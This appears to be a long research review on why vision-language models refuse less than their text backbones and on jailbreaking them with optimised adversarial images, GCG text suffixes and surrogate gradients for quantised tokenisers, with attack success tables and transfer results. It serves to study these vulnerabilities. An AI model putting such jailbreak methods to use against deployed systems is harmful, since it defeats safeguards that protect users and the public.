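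Every VLM produced more harmful answers than its backbone. LLaVA's rate was 27.5 points higher than Vicuna's with the jailbreak prompts and 6 points higher without them, assuming the reported percentages are differences in points. With 40 plain questions, 6 points is only two or three answers. The gap with jailbreak prompts is based on many more answers and is consistent with the result for LLaVA-13B in the table above. The other two pairs produced less harmful content than LLaVA and Vicuna.

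The hand labels have limits as well. On a sample of 100 answers, agreement between annotators was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The questions also covered topics such as political campaigning and unqualified legal advice, which OpenAI's policies prohibited but other developers may never have trained their models to refuse. Because the VLMs always received an image, this experiment can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of attaching a picture. Zong and colleagues' comparison is better evidence that the backbone itself changed because it separates the two effects.

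### Harmful data, forgetting or a drift towards compliance

One explanation is that the training data contain harmful material. LLaVA's instruction data include ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that people shared online, and conversations that a language model wrote about images. Zong and colleagues ran Llama-Guard over the data and found 247 unsafe examples, including explicit sexual material, insults directed at religions, references to drug abuse, and jailbreak prompts. They suspect that Llama-Guard missed others.

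Llama-Guard flagged 247 of the roughly 665,000 examples in LLaVA's data, but a small amount of harmful data can matter. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a VLM from Google, on harmful data from narrow domains. The resulting misbehaviour spread to unrelated tasks, and even a mixture with 10% harmful data caused substantial damage. But 10% is more than 200 times the share flagged in LLaVA's data, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether 247 examples could do the same.

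Retraining LLaVA without those examples tests this more directly. Training on the original data raised the 13B model's answer rate under attack by 24.4 points, while training on the cleaned data raised it by 13.7. Removing the flagged examples therefore undid a bit less than half of the increase. On plain requests to the 7B model, it undid only about a fifth, though when measured with Llama-Guard, the cleaned 7B model answered more of these requests than the original LLaVA did (9.4% against 6.9%).

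The LoRA versions of LLaVA offer some further support for the harmful-data explanation. When the training data included the harmful examples, they answered more harmful requests than the fully trained versions. Under attack, for instance, the 13B LoRA model answered 82.7%, against 74.2% for the fully trained one. After the data was cleaned, the rates were almost equal, at 63.3% and 63.5%. This fits Zong and colleagues' suspicion that LoRA learns more readily from a small set of harmful examples. But even the models trained on cleaned data had higher rates than Vicuna, at 49.8%.

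Lee and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on LLaVA's training data after removing every example in which a newer version of Llama-Guard flagged the text or an image classifier flagged the image. They then tested the model on text alone. The average attack success rate rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, as judged by the same version of Llama-Guard.

That average makes the change in ordinary refusals look rather dramatic because nearly all of its weight falls on WildJailbreak, the larger of its two benchmarks, which is built around jailbreak tactics that real users have tried. The rate rose from 10.9% to 58.1% on WildJailbreak and from 6.5% to 26.2% on SorryBench, the other benchmark. Filters would have to miss a lot of harmful material to account for increases this large, so harmful examples seem unlikely to be the main cause, although they probably make things worse.

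Another explanation is that visual instruction training makes a model more compliant in general. Nearly every example in the data pairs an instruction with a helpful answer, so training keeps raising the probability of answering. The model might then become more willing to answer any request, including those it used to refuse by mistake. This happened on the harmless half of XSTest, where the answer rate rose from 74.0% for Vicuna-7B to 91.2% for LLaVA-7B. Taken alone, this drop in over-refusal is an improvement.

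Lee and colleagues found the same tendency in their model, whose refusal rate on harmless XSTest questions fell from 68.0% to 19.6%. The starting rate is oddly high, because Zong and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 68.4% of the same questions and refused only 31.6%. The two groups may have used different system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's request) or different lists of refusal phrases. Refusals fell in both studies, but the 48-point drop is not a firm estimate.

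It is also possible that the model lost its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, offers a way to check. Its measure of how well someone separates two kinds of cases is

$$d'=z(\text{share of harmless requests answered})-z(\text{share of unsafe requests answered})$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. A model that separates the two kinds well has a high $d'$. Under the theory's assumptions, a model that simply becomes readier to answer everything keeps the same $d'$.

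In the table's XSTest columns, $d'$ is 1.95 for Vicuna-7B and 1.98 for LLaVA-7B, and 2.28 and 2.33 for the 13B pair. Both LLaVA models therefore appear to distinguish unsafe questions from harmless ones about as well as Vicuna did, while answering more of both. From Llama-2-7B-Chat to MiniGPT-v2, $d'$ falls slightly, from 2.36 to 2.19. With only 450 questions, differences of around 0.2 could easily be due to chance, and phrase matching adds its own errors. Still, these results fit a drift towards compliance much better than a collapse of the model's ability to recognise harm. The LoRA version of LLaVA-7B is an exception, with a $d'$ of 1.67, which might reflect its greater sensitivity to harmful examples.

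Pantazopoulos and colleagues favour forgetting as the explanation. They treat refusal as a separate task, which a model forgets if later training doesn't include it. To their knowledge, LLaVA's data collection did not include refusals of malicious requests. They also considered "competing objectives", the conflict between answering the user and following restrictions, but guessed that this affects backbones and VLMs equally.

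Teaching a language model to see can weaken its refusals without a broad loss of language skills, though the evidence on whether other abilities decline too is mixed. Zong and colleagues found that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 48.6% for Vicuna-7B to 36.5% for LLaVA-7B. The two models were nearly equal on AlpacaEval, which compares the quality of answers to ordinary instructions. MiniGPT-v2 lost about 4 points on MMLU. Lee and colleagues found that their model's refusals weakened badly while its general usefulness on text hardly changed.

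Forgetting and drift are partly two descriptions of the same process. The training data reward answers and contain hardly any refusals, so the model gets little practice at refusing and becomes more likely to answer. The results don't look like a purely random loss of old skills. The best-supported account is that training on almost nothing but compliance makes models more compliant, and that a few harmful examples add to the effect.

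### Changes inside the backbone

Lee and colleagues also looked for the place where the damage occurs. Earlier research on text-only models had identified "safety layers", a group of layers in the middle of the network that matter most for recognising and declining malicious requests. In Llama-2-7B-Chat these are layers 6 to 14 of 32. Lee and colleagues gave the same potentially harmful questions to the model before and after visual training, and compared the vectors that each layer produced for the last token. Their measure was cosine similarity,

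$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

The similarity was close to 1 in the earliest layers, about 0.5 in the safety layers and about 0.2 in the deepest ones. It declined as training went on, but it was already relatively low in the safety layers at an early stage. This doesn't yet show that the safety layers are responsible for weaker refusals, because the deepest layers changed more and each layer works on the output of the layers before it. A change in layer 3, for example, can alter the vectors of layer 10 even if layer 10's weights stay the same.

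Lee and colleagues got better evidence by repeating the visual training with the safety layers frozen. The model still learned to handle images and kept more of its refusals on text. When they instead froze layers 15 to 31, where the vectors had changed most, safety still declined. That group contains 17 layers and the safety layers number only nine, so the benefit can't come simply from training fewer weights and seems to depend on which layers are frozen.

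Freezing the safety layers brought only modest gains when harmful requests came with images. Lee and colleagues infer that much of what the original model had learned about safety applies to text. If so, a VLM would still be vulnerable even if it kept all of the original model's refusals. InstructBLIP offers a way to examine this possibility more closely.

Newer work suggests that refusals depend on an even smaller part of the network. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched ten VLMs for individual neurons that drive refusals of harmful text. They replaced each candidate's activity with its average on harmless requests and measured whether the probability of a refusal fell. After finding a set of these neurons, they silenced them and searched again, since other neurons can take over when some are disabled. They found an average of 88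 neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total.

Silencing all of a model's safety neurons lowered its refusal rate by 9 to 33 points on harmful requests like those used to identify the neurons. Because refusal relies so heavily on these few neurons, training that changes them for unrelated reasons could weaken it. But Li, Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the VLMs with their backbones, so they haven't shown that visual training damages these neurons.

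### Refusals in newer models

Zong and colleagues tested models from 2023, and training methods have changed since. LLaVA's visual instruction tuning came last, after Vicuna had learned to refuse, so no later stage restored the refusals that the tuning weakened. Pantazopoulos and colleagues recommended including safety in all training stages, or at least in the final one.

Qwen3-VL's training has several stages after the backbone learns to process images. One fine-tunes the smaller models' backbones on text from stronger models. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* presents this as a way to improve reasoning, but if the stronger models' answers include refusals, it could also restore some refusals that the visual training had weakened.

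Recent VLMs refuse most harmful text-only requests. Li, Zhang and colleagues sent 472 such requests to ten models and had GPT-4o judge the answers. Refusal rates ranged from 79.2% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 99.6% for Qwen3.5-9B. Three Qwen3-VL models with 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters refused 85.6%, 97.0% and 97.8%. The ten models declined only 1% to 6% of a set of ordinary harmless requests, so they were not simply refusing everything.

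Six of the ten models, including those in the Qwen3-VL family, started from a text-only backbone. The other four were trained as natively multimodal models, and that group has both the highest and the lowest refusal rates, so training on images from the start doesn't guarantee better refusals. High refusal rates also don't prove that adding vision has stopped weakening refusals, because the study doesn't include the backbones for comparison. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% of these requests, which would be a serious decline if its backbone refused 99% before training on images, but an improvement if it refused 80%.

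A VLM can also learn a new skill without learning to refuse harmful uses of it. Developers now train VLMs to mark objects in a picture with a point or a box, because robots and programs that operate a screen can act on these marks directly. For *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests about images. The requests in each pair differ only in whether they ask for a written answer or a location in the picture.

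Five VLMs often refused a harmful request when it called for a written answer but complied when it called for marking an object in the image with a point or a box. Averaged over the models, the refusal rate was 31 to 59 percentage points lower for the marking requests, depending on the kind of harm. System prompts about safety did not eliminate the difference. Both requests in a pair concern the same harmful content, so the image can't explain the difference. A likely reason is that the models learned to mark objects from examples in which marking them was always the right response. That would be the same problem as in LLaVA's training data, confined to one kind of output. A test that only checks whether a VLM refuses in writing would miss it.

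### InstructBLIP as a control case

VLMs may answer harmful requests about pictures because visual training weakens the refusals of their language model backbone. InstructBLIP is a useful test of this explanation because its backbone was frozen during that training. If it still answers such requests at a high rate, there must be another cause.

Zong and colleagues included it when they compared ten VLMs on the test set of VLGuard, a collection of images and instructions that they built mainly to restore refusals through further training. The test set has 558 harmless images and 442 harmful ones. Each harmless image comes with a safe instruction and an unsafe one. In one example, the image shows a woman listening to a musician, and the unsafe instruction asks for personal details about the people in it. Each harmful image, such as one that offers dubious medical advice, comes with a single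 instruction that the model should decline. The table shows the percentage of requests that several of the models answered.

| VLM | Backbone | Backbone weights changed? | Unsafe request, harmless image | Harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | Vicuna-v1.1-7B | No | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | Vicuna-v1.1-13B | No | 96.4 | 98.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Vicuna-v1.5-7B | Yes | 87.5 | 72.6 |
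| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Vicuna-v1.5-13B | Yes | 80.7 | 55.9 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Yes, with LoRA | 88.2 | 87.3 |

Answer rates across the ten VLMs ranged from 62% to 99% for unsafe requests with harmless images and from 42% to 99% for harmful images. InstructBLIP, whose backbone had not changed, answered more often than LLaVA. So a VLM can fail this test even if its backbone is unchanged, and freezing the backbone is not enough to make it refuse.

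Zong and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaVA-7B on text-only safety examples, together with some of its original data. This reduced its answers to plain AdvBench requests to zero, and its answer rate under the suffix attack fell from 78.3% to 8.9%. But its answer rate for unsafe requests about harmless images barely changed, falling from 87.5% to 85.1%. The rate for harmful images fell somewhat more, from 72.6% to 56.6%.

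Adding an image may suppress refusals that would otherwise work. *VLM-Guard* (2025) proposes that the language model's internal representations clearly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but that adding images, which occupy a different region from text, blurs this separation. The Q-Former might also contribute, since its training favoured visual tokens that lead to helpful answers.

InstructBLIP's results don't establish that the images made it answer unsafe requests, because this comparison didn't test Vicuna on the same requests as text. Vicuna might have answered many of them too. GPT-4 with vision wrote VLGuard's unsafe instructions to break OpenAI's usage policies, which also cover political content and tailored medical or legal advice. A model that refuses nearly all of AdvBench could still explain a legal document. Similarly, the text-only safety training may have failed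 to carry over because of the images or because VLGuard's requests are of a different kind.

Vicuna's own refusals are also weak. Its developers fine-tuned it on ShareGPT conversations, so it probably learned to refuse largely by imitating ChatGPT's refusals in them. Even Vicuna-v1.5-7B, a newer version than InstructBLIP's, answered 69.4% of AdvBench requests under the suffix attack, while Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 7.5%. If InstructBLIP's older Vicuna rarely refused to begin with, that would be enough to explain InstructBLIP's high answer rates. And because InstructBLIP and LLaVA use different versions of Vicuna, we can't attribute the gap between them to freezing.

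InstructBLIP's high answer rate counts every reply that wasn't a refusal, so some of the replies counted as failures may have been too short or too poor to help anyone with a harmful request. Many of the answers InstructBLIP was trained on were only a word or two long. On VLGuard's safe instructions, GPT-4 with vision chose InstructBLIP's answers over reference answers only about 10% of the time, compared with 19% to 22% for LLaVA-1.5.

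A better control would start from a backbone with strong refusals, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat, and train only the connector. Researchers could then give the backbone each request with a written description of the picture, and give the VLM the same request with the picture itself. Because the backbone's weights would be the same in both cases, any fall in refusals would have to come from the way the picture enters the model.

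## Can an image be optimised to switch off a model's refusals?

InstructBLIP answered most of VLGuard's unsafe requests when they came with ordinary pictures, so an attacker hardly needs an optimised image to jailbreak it. For a model that refuses more often, an attacker with its weights can compute an image that makes refusals unlikely. Several groups showed in 2023 that this works on open VLMs. It is less clear whether the attack works because images are continuous, and whether a well-chosen string of text would work just as well.

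### Why pixels are easier to search than words

The usual argument starts from the fact that an image can change gradually. Each pixel holds three numbers from 0 to 255, and changing one of them by 1 is practically invisible. However, the attacker's program works with fractions, while image files store whole numbers, so the values are rounded when the file is saved. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (2025) notes that this rounding can weaken or even break an adversarial image. The researchers reduced the problem by simulating the rounding error while they computed the image.

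Every operation between the pixels and the probability of an output token is differentiable, so an attacker can calculate how fast that probability changes as the pixels change. The attacker can use the same gradient calculation as in InstructBLIP's training, continued back to the pixels.

Suppose a loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model is likely to produce the output that the attacker wants. If the gradient for pixel value $j$ is $g_j$, then a small change $\delta_j$ to each value alters the loss by approximately

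$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta)-\mathcal{L}(x)\approx\sum_j g_j\,\delta_j$$

The attacker uses the sign of $g_j$ to decide whether to raise or lower that value. These small effects add up. An InstructBLIP image has 150,528 values. If changing a single value by one step lowers the loss by 0.00002 on average, changing all of them lowers it by about 3. When the loss is a negative log-probability, that makes the desired output about 20 times as likely. The approximation holds only for small changes, so the attacker's program recomputes the gradients and repeats the process.

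Words can't be changed by small amounts, so an attacker working with text has to swap whole words. With 32 positions and a dictionary of 10,000 words, there are about 320,000 ways to change a single word, and the attacker can only be sure what a swap does by running the model on it. Gradients can still suggest promising swaps, since each word has an embedding. But a gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change to that embedding, while a swap replaces it with another word's embedding, which may be too far away for the prediction to hold.

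Qi and colleagues add a count to this argument. In MiniGPT-4, an open VLM closely related to InstructBLIP, an image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 32 visual tokens. They compared the number of possible images with the number of possible texts of the same length in tokens:

$$256^{3\times224\times224}\approx10^{362507}\qquad\text{against}\qquad(10^4)^{32}=10^{128}$$

The larger number of possible images is, by itself, little evidence that images make attacks easier. A safe with a six-digit code has more combinations than one with a four-digit code, and it is harder to open. Having more images to choose from helps an attacker only if enough of them work and there is a way to find them. Nobody could try every image or all $10^{128}$ texts, so both searches depend on guidance. Many of the images also differ from one another only by a step or two in the values of a few pixels, and the model will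 treat most of those alike.

Images may have another advantage besides being easy to search. Visual tokens need not match any word, so an image might produce some refusal-suppressing vectors that no text can.

### An image computed from 66 sentences

Qi and colleagues started from a small corpus of 66 insulting sentences, of which 21 were about a gender, 28 about a race and 17 about humanity as a whole. They then looked for the image that makes these sentences most likely. If the sentences are $y_1,\dots,y_m$ and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of images allowed, the adversarial image is

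$$x_{\text{adv}}=\underset{x\in\mathcal{B}}{\arg\min}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}-\log p(y_i\mid x)$$

This has almost the same form as the loss that Dai and colleagues used to train InstructBLIP. Training changes the model's parameters, whereas here they stay fixed and the image changes. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also points out this parallel.

The idea came from prompt tuning, in which a developer adapts a language model by optimising a soft prompt on examples of a task. This can work about as well as fine-tuning the model. Qi and colleagues regard their attack as technically the same as prompt tuning, with the 66 sentences as the examples and a "jailbroken mode" as the task. So although a frozen backbone keeps its refusals during visual training, an attacker may still be able to get the effect of harmful fine-tuning through the input.

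The attacker optimises the image without using the requests they eventually want answered, then puts it in front of any new request.

To test this, the researchers wrote 40 harmful requests in four categories: attacks on people's identity, disinformation, violence and crime, and X-risk (malice towards humanity). They sampled ten answers to each request and judged by hand whether the model had complied. Some of the adversarial images started as a photograph of a panda, and each pixel value could change by at most 16, 32 or 64 on a scale of 0 to 255. Another started from random noise and had no such limit. The table shows how often MiniGPT-4 complied, in per cent. The last row shows a comparison attack that used text instead of an image.

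| Input placed before the request | Identity attack | Disinformation | Violence and crime | X-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panda picture | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Adversarial image, up to 16 steps | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Adversarial image, up to 32 steps | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Adversarial image, up to 64 steps | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| Adversarial image, no limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
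| Optimised text | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

All the adversarial images raised compliance in all four categories. But the first row is high for a model that is supposed to refuse, since MiniGPT-4 complied with about half of the requests about violence and crime when the picture was an ordinary panda. The best adversarial image raised this to 87.3%, so much of that compliance occurred without the attack. The increase for identity attacks, from 26.2% to 78.5%, is more impressive.

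The X-risk figures come from very little data. The percentages in the table fit a split of 13, 9, 15 and 3 requests across the four categories, which would mean only three X-risk requests and 30 answers. The peak of 73.3% would then be 22 answers, and the drop to 53.3% for the next image would be only six fewer. A sample this small may be why a looser limit seems to help less.

Surprisingly, the image was universal. The corpus contains insults and no instructions, yet the image made MiniGPT-4 more willing to give instructions for violent crimes and to write disinformation. Qi and colleagues also tried 1,000 requests from an existing collection written to provoke harmful answers from language models. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 9.4% of the answers with an ordinary image and between 20.7% and 24.7% with the adversarial ones. A few of the flagged answers contained self-harm instructions,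 a subject absent from the corpus.

Their explanation is that a language model can pick up a general pattern from a few examples, and that the pattern here is harmfulness rather than insults. This fits Gulati and Raval's finding that misbehaviour learned from narrow harmful data can spread to unrelated tasks, but the explanation is still only plausible. One could test it by computing an image from 66 harmless sentences. If that image also raised compliance, pushing the model towards fixed answers of any kind would be enough to weaken its refusals, much as visual instruction tuning on mostly harmless data weakened those of LLaVA's backbone.

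### Results on InstructBLIP and a stronger backbone

The researchers tested InstructBLIP automatically with 1,225 text openings that tend to provoke toxic continuations. Perspective API, a tool that scores text for toxicity, found at least one toxic attribute in 34.2% of the model's continuations with an ordinary image and 61.3% with the adversarial image that stayed closest to the original. A second classifier showed a similar rise, from 36.4% to 63.2%. Looser limits on pixel changes brought no further increase, and results varied by several percentage points between runs, so the differences among the adversarial images probably mean little.

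These figures are weaker evidence of a jailbreak than the hand-judged answers from MiniGPT-4, because continuing a toxic text is different from answering a request that the model was trained to refuse. They do suggest that feeding the question into the Q-Former offers little protection. If the researchers ran InstructBLIP in its standard form, the same image produced different visual tokens for each of the 1,225 openings and still had a large effect overall.

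Both models use Vicuna, whose refusals are weak. Qi and colleagues therefore also attacked a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-13B-Chat, which had much more thorough refusal training. Unlike LLaVA's original developers, they kept the backbone frozen to preserve its refusals. With an ordinary image, 9.2% of the model's continuations were toxic. The strongest adversarial image raised this to 52.3%. Since the backbone's weights were the same for both images, visual training can't have caused the increase. The low rate with an ordinary image also suggests that adding a picture did little harm by itself here, and that the increase came from the optimised pixels.

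### The same attack with text

Qi and colleagues then ran their attack with text to test whether images are easier to optimise than text. They replaced the 32 visual tokens with the embeddings of 32 text tokens and searched for the tokens that made the same 66 sentences most likely. The text didn't have to make sense. They searched with AutoPrompt, an existing method that uses gradients to choose possible word swaps and then tries them out.

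The text search took roughly 12 times as much computation as the image attack, but its loss remained higher than that of even the most tightly limited image. It weakened refusals of identity attacks and disinformation, but barely affected X-risk and cut compliance with violence and crime requests to less than half. Perhaps the 32 strange tokens made the model give useless answers instead of refusing. The gap between the text and image attacks was smaller on the toxic openings. MiniGPT-4's continuations were toxic 54.8% of the time with optimised text, compared with 53.6% to 67.2% with the adversarial images and 34.8% without an attack.

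This result comes from one search method on one model. Qi and colleagues caution that no theory guarantees an advantage for images and that better text search might narrow the gap.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, provided evidence that text attacks were failing because the search methods were weak. They first tried to make Vicuna produce specific toxic words by adding 30 tokens to a harmless conversation. The better of two search methods succeeded in at most 8% of cases, which could mean that Vicuna is robust or that the search is poor.

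To find out which, they built puzzles with known solutions. After the word "Barack", for example, a language model almost always continues with "Obama", but a few unusual preceding texts make it produce a closing bracket instead. For each puzzle, the researchers ran an older model, GPT-2, on up to a million short token sequences until they found one that led to such a rare continuation. They then gave the two search methods the same task. The better method solved 11.1% of the puzzles and the other 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. Brute force had already solved every puzzle, so a failed search by these methods is very weak evidence that no successful text exists.

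Carlini and colleagues computed images that made a VLM begin its answer with a chosen toxic text, and succeeded in every case on the open models MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter. LLaVA required the smallest changes to the image. They call it ten times more vulnerable than the others, though the average changes they report differ by a factor of only three to five. They optimised each image to produce one particular output, unlike the universal images above.

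From these results, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search would jailbreak text-only models too. They gave two reasons. The first is that images prove that some input vectors make a language model produce harmful output. But those vectors may not correspond to any words, so the conjecture doesn't quite follow. The second is that the available search methods miss solutions known to exist. This removes the evidence for robustness, but it doesn't show that a search can find text that jailbreaks the models.

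### A better text search

The conjecture held up within weeks. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search for a string of tokens to add after a harmful request. It works much like AutoPrompt, except that it considers swaps at every position in the string before choosing one, whereas AutoPrompt picks a position first and considers swaps only there.

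They also designed the added string to make the model begin its answer by agreeing to the request, rather than to make a corpus of insults likely. The simple suffix in Zong and colleagues' test had the same purpose.

The table compares the two methods on the same goals, with the same number of model runs per step. In the first test, the model had to produce one exact harmful string. In the second, the researchers optimised a separate suffix for each request. In the third, they optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 others. In the last two tests, an attack counted as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply. All figures are percentages.

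| Model | Search | Exact string | Separate suffix per request | One suffix, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 98 |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88 | 99 | 98 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 | 35 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57 | 56 | 84 |

GCG is clearly better than the older AutoPrompt search at forcing an exact string and at attacking Llama-2, but AutoPrompt does about as well on ordinary harmful requests to Vicuna. Qi and colleagues used AutoPrompt on a VLM with a Vicuna backbone and got rather poor results. The search method alone can't explain those results if AutoPrompt gets 98% of new requests answered when it optimises for an agreeable first sentence. Qi and colleagues' goal of making 66 unrelated insults likely is probably much harder for a search that can only swap words. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different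 versions of Vicuna and different rules for judging answers.

Zou and colleagues showed that a universal text attack can work on a model with fairly strong refusals, so the discreteness of words does not seem enough to make text-only models safe. Continuous image inputs may still reduce the computation needed for the search and give the attacker a wider choice of input vectors. An attacker can also optimise an image and a text suffix together, as described in *Align is not Enough* (2025), which reports better results for this method than for the existing attacks it was compared with.

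### Models that turn images into discrete tokens

Some models remove the continuity. Chameleon, a family of open models from Meta, represents an image as a series of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, as it does with text. An encoder first computes 1,024 vectors for the image. A step called quantisation then replaces each vector $h_i$ with the closest entry in a fixed list of vectors $e_1,\dots,e_K$, the codebook:

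$$q_i=\underset{k}{\arg\min}\;\lVert h_i-e_k\rVert$$

Suppose the vectors have just one number each and the codebook contains 0, 1 and 2. Encoder outputs of 0.6 and 0.7 both become 1, the nearest entry. A slight change in the pixels can flip the token from 0 to 1 when the output is near 0.5, but it usually leaves the token unchanged. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the attacker can't use it to work out how to change the pixels.

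Quantisation is not differentiable, so it blocks the gradients used to optimise an attack image. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) got around this by training a small differentiable network to imitate the quantisation step. They ran the model with this network in place and used its gradients to optimise the image. One version of the network passes vectors directly to the language model, and the other outputs a weighted mixture of vocabulary tokens.

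Rando and colleagues tried the attack on 80 harmful requests, with a separate image for each, and had two language models judge the answers. The smaller Chameleon, with 7 billion parameters, is a harder target than Vicuna and gave harmful answers to only 2.5% of the requests without an attack. Images raised this to 70.0% with the first version of the imitation and 71.3% with the second, while GCG's optimised text raised it to 63.8%. They estimate that the text search took about 2.7 times as much computation per successful attack, although it adjusted only 20 tokens, compared with 1,024 for the image.

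These image results come from a modified model in which the imitation replaced the real quantisation step. When the researchers restored the real step, the success rate fell to 47.5% for images made with the mixture version and to zero for the others. Optimised text therefore did better than optimised images against the model as Meta released it, the reverse of the comparison in the paper's abstract. The images that failed completely were made with an imitation that could pass on vectors between codebook entries. The attack probably came to depend on such vectors, which real quantisation removes. This suggests that ordinary VLMs may be vulnerable partly because their visual tokens, unlike discrete ones, need not match any word.

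Images still got harmful answers to nearly half of the requests from a model that otherwise almost never gave any, so the vulnerability remains. Images also have an advantage in avoiding detection. A common filter for text attacks measures perplexity, or how poorly the model predicts each token. GCG's odd strings raised perplexity, while the adversarial images had lower perplexity than ordinary pictures. However, a defence that changes the model's internal representations, trained only on text attacks, cut the success rate of Rando and colleagues' images to between 0% and 3.8%, even with the imitation in place.

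Two more recent papers disagree about how much protection quantisation gives. *Q-MLLM* (2025) adds a quantisation step to a VLM as a defence. In its experiments, a gradient attack steadily reduced its loss on LLaVA-1.5 but stalled on the quantised model, and the paper concludes that gradient attacks are fundamentally incompatible with discrete representations. The stalled loss shows that blocking gradients stops an attack that relies on them directly, but an adversarial image may still exist, and an attacker with a differentiable substitute for the quantisation step might find it. Carlini and colleagues' puzzles are a reason not to draw that kind of conclusion from a failed search.

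In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) used a simpler attack that targets the encoder just before quantisation. It pushes the encoder's vectors as far as possible from their original positions, so that many of them map to different codebook entries. The attack doesn't require a gradient through the quantisation step or knowledge of the codebook.

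They tested image classification, not refusals. To measure robustness, they also attacked the whole system, using an approximate gradient for the quantisation step. One classifier built on a discrete tokeniser averaged 84.1% accuracy on three datasets. Changing each pixel value by at most 2 of 255 steps reduced its accuracy to zero, so quantisation by itself gave it no robustness. They also made a multimodal language model give a chosen, malicious caption by matching an image's tokens to those of another picture. Making a model misdescribe a photograph is easier than making it answer something it was trained to refuse, so this result doesn't contradict the 47.5% for Chameleon, but it does make the strong claim in *Q-MLLM* hard to accept.

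Continuity therefore seems helpful to an attacker but not essential. It makes the search more reliable and reduces the compute needed, but approximate gradients can provide much of the same benefit.

### What this means for open-weight models

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has more direct options than an adversarial image, such as fine-tuning the refusals away or interfering with the model while it runs. Rando and colleagues tried a method that finds a direction in the model's internal vectors associated with refusing and subtracts it. This produced harmful answers to 81.3% of new requests. Their best universal image achieved 72.5%, even with the modified quantisation step.

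Adversarial images matter more when a company offers an open-weight model as an online service. Customers can't change the weights on the company's servers, but they can download an identical copy, optimise an image against it and upload that image to the service. This gives them the advantages of a white-box attack against a system that only accepts inputs. Qi and colleagues consider such services inherently vulnerable for this reason. They also point out that a universal image can spread online to people who can use it without technical knowledge. If the company has fine-tuned the model, the attack is less certain to work because it has to transfer from the public version. The company can also purify uploaded images or filter the answers, whereas someone running their own copy can leave those protections out.

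The attack in *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) combines text with adversarial images computed from the vision encoder alone. Many VLMs use a public encoder such as CLIP, so attackers may be able to optimise images against a VLM even if its developer keeps the language model secret.

The design of newer open models does not appear to rule out the attack. In Qwen3-VL, for example, the output probabilities are differentiable with respect to the pixels, as they are in LLaVA. But Qi et al., Carlini et al. and Rando et al. all tested models from 2023 and 2024, most of which refused much less reliably than current ones. Better refusal training could make a working image harder to find or limit how many requests it works for.

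Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Seeing the Threat*, tested somewhat newer models with harmful requests and images altered by gradient methods, and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. InternVL 2.5 clearly refused 97% of the requests and Qwen 2.5 VL 91%, and each failed to refuse only 2%. The older LLaVA-1.5 failed to refuse 19%. These figures measure resistance to a white-box attack only if the images were computed separately on each model's own weights, as an attacker with a copy of an open-weight model would do.

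## Do optimised images also work on other models?

An attacker who doesn't have the weights of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini has to compute an adversarial image on an open model, called the surrogate, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. If such images rarely transfer, attackers have to rely on black-box methods that need no gradients, and adversarial images mainly threaten models whose weights are public.

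### Early signs of transfer

Qi and colleagues computed each adversarial image on one model and tested it on two others. An image computed on MiniGPT-4 raised InstructBLIP's share of toxic continuations from 34.2% to 57.5%, nearly as high as with an image computed on InstructBLIP itself.

The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations, using the strongest of four images for each pair of models. Many of the other images did much worse, and an appendix gives the results for all four. LLaVA is the version with the frozen Llama-2 backbone.

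| Image computed on | Used on | Ordinary image | Strongest of four | Other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | 34.2 | 57.5 | 50.7 to 56.5 |
| InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | 34.8 | 52.4 | 37.2 to 49.5 |
| LLaVA | InstructBLIP | 34.2 | 46.5 | 33.7 to 35.5 |
| LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | 34.8 | 44.8 | 29.7 to 31.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | 9.2 | 17.9 | 6.5 to 12.3 |
| InstructBLIP | LLaVA | 9.2 | 20.6 | 6.6 to 10.1 |

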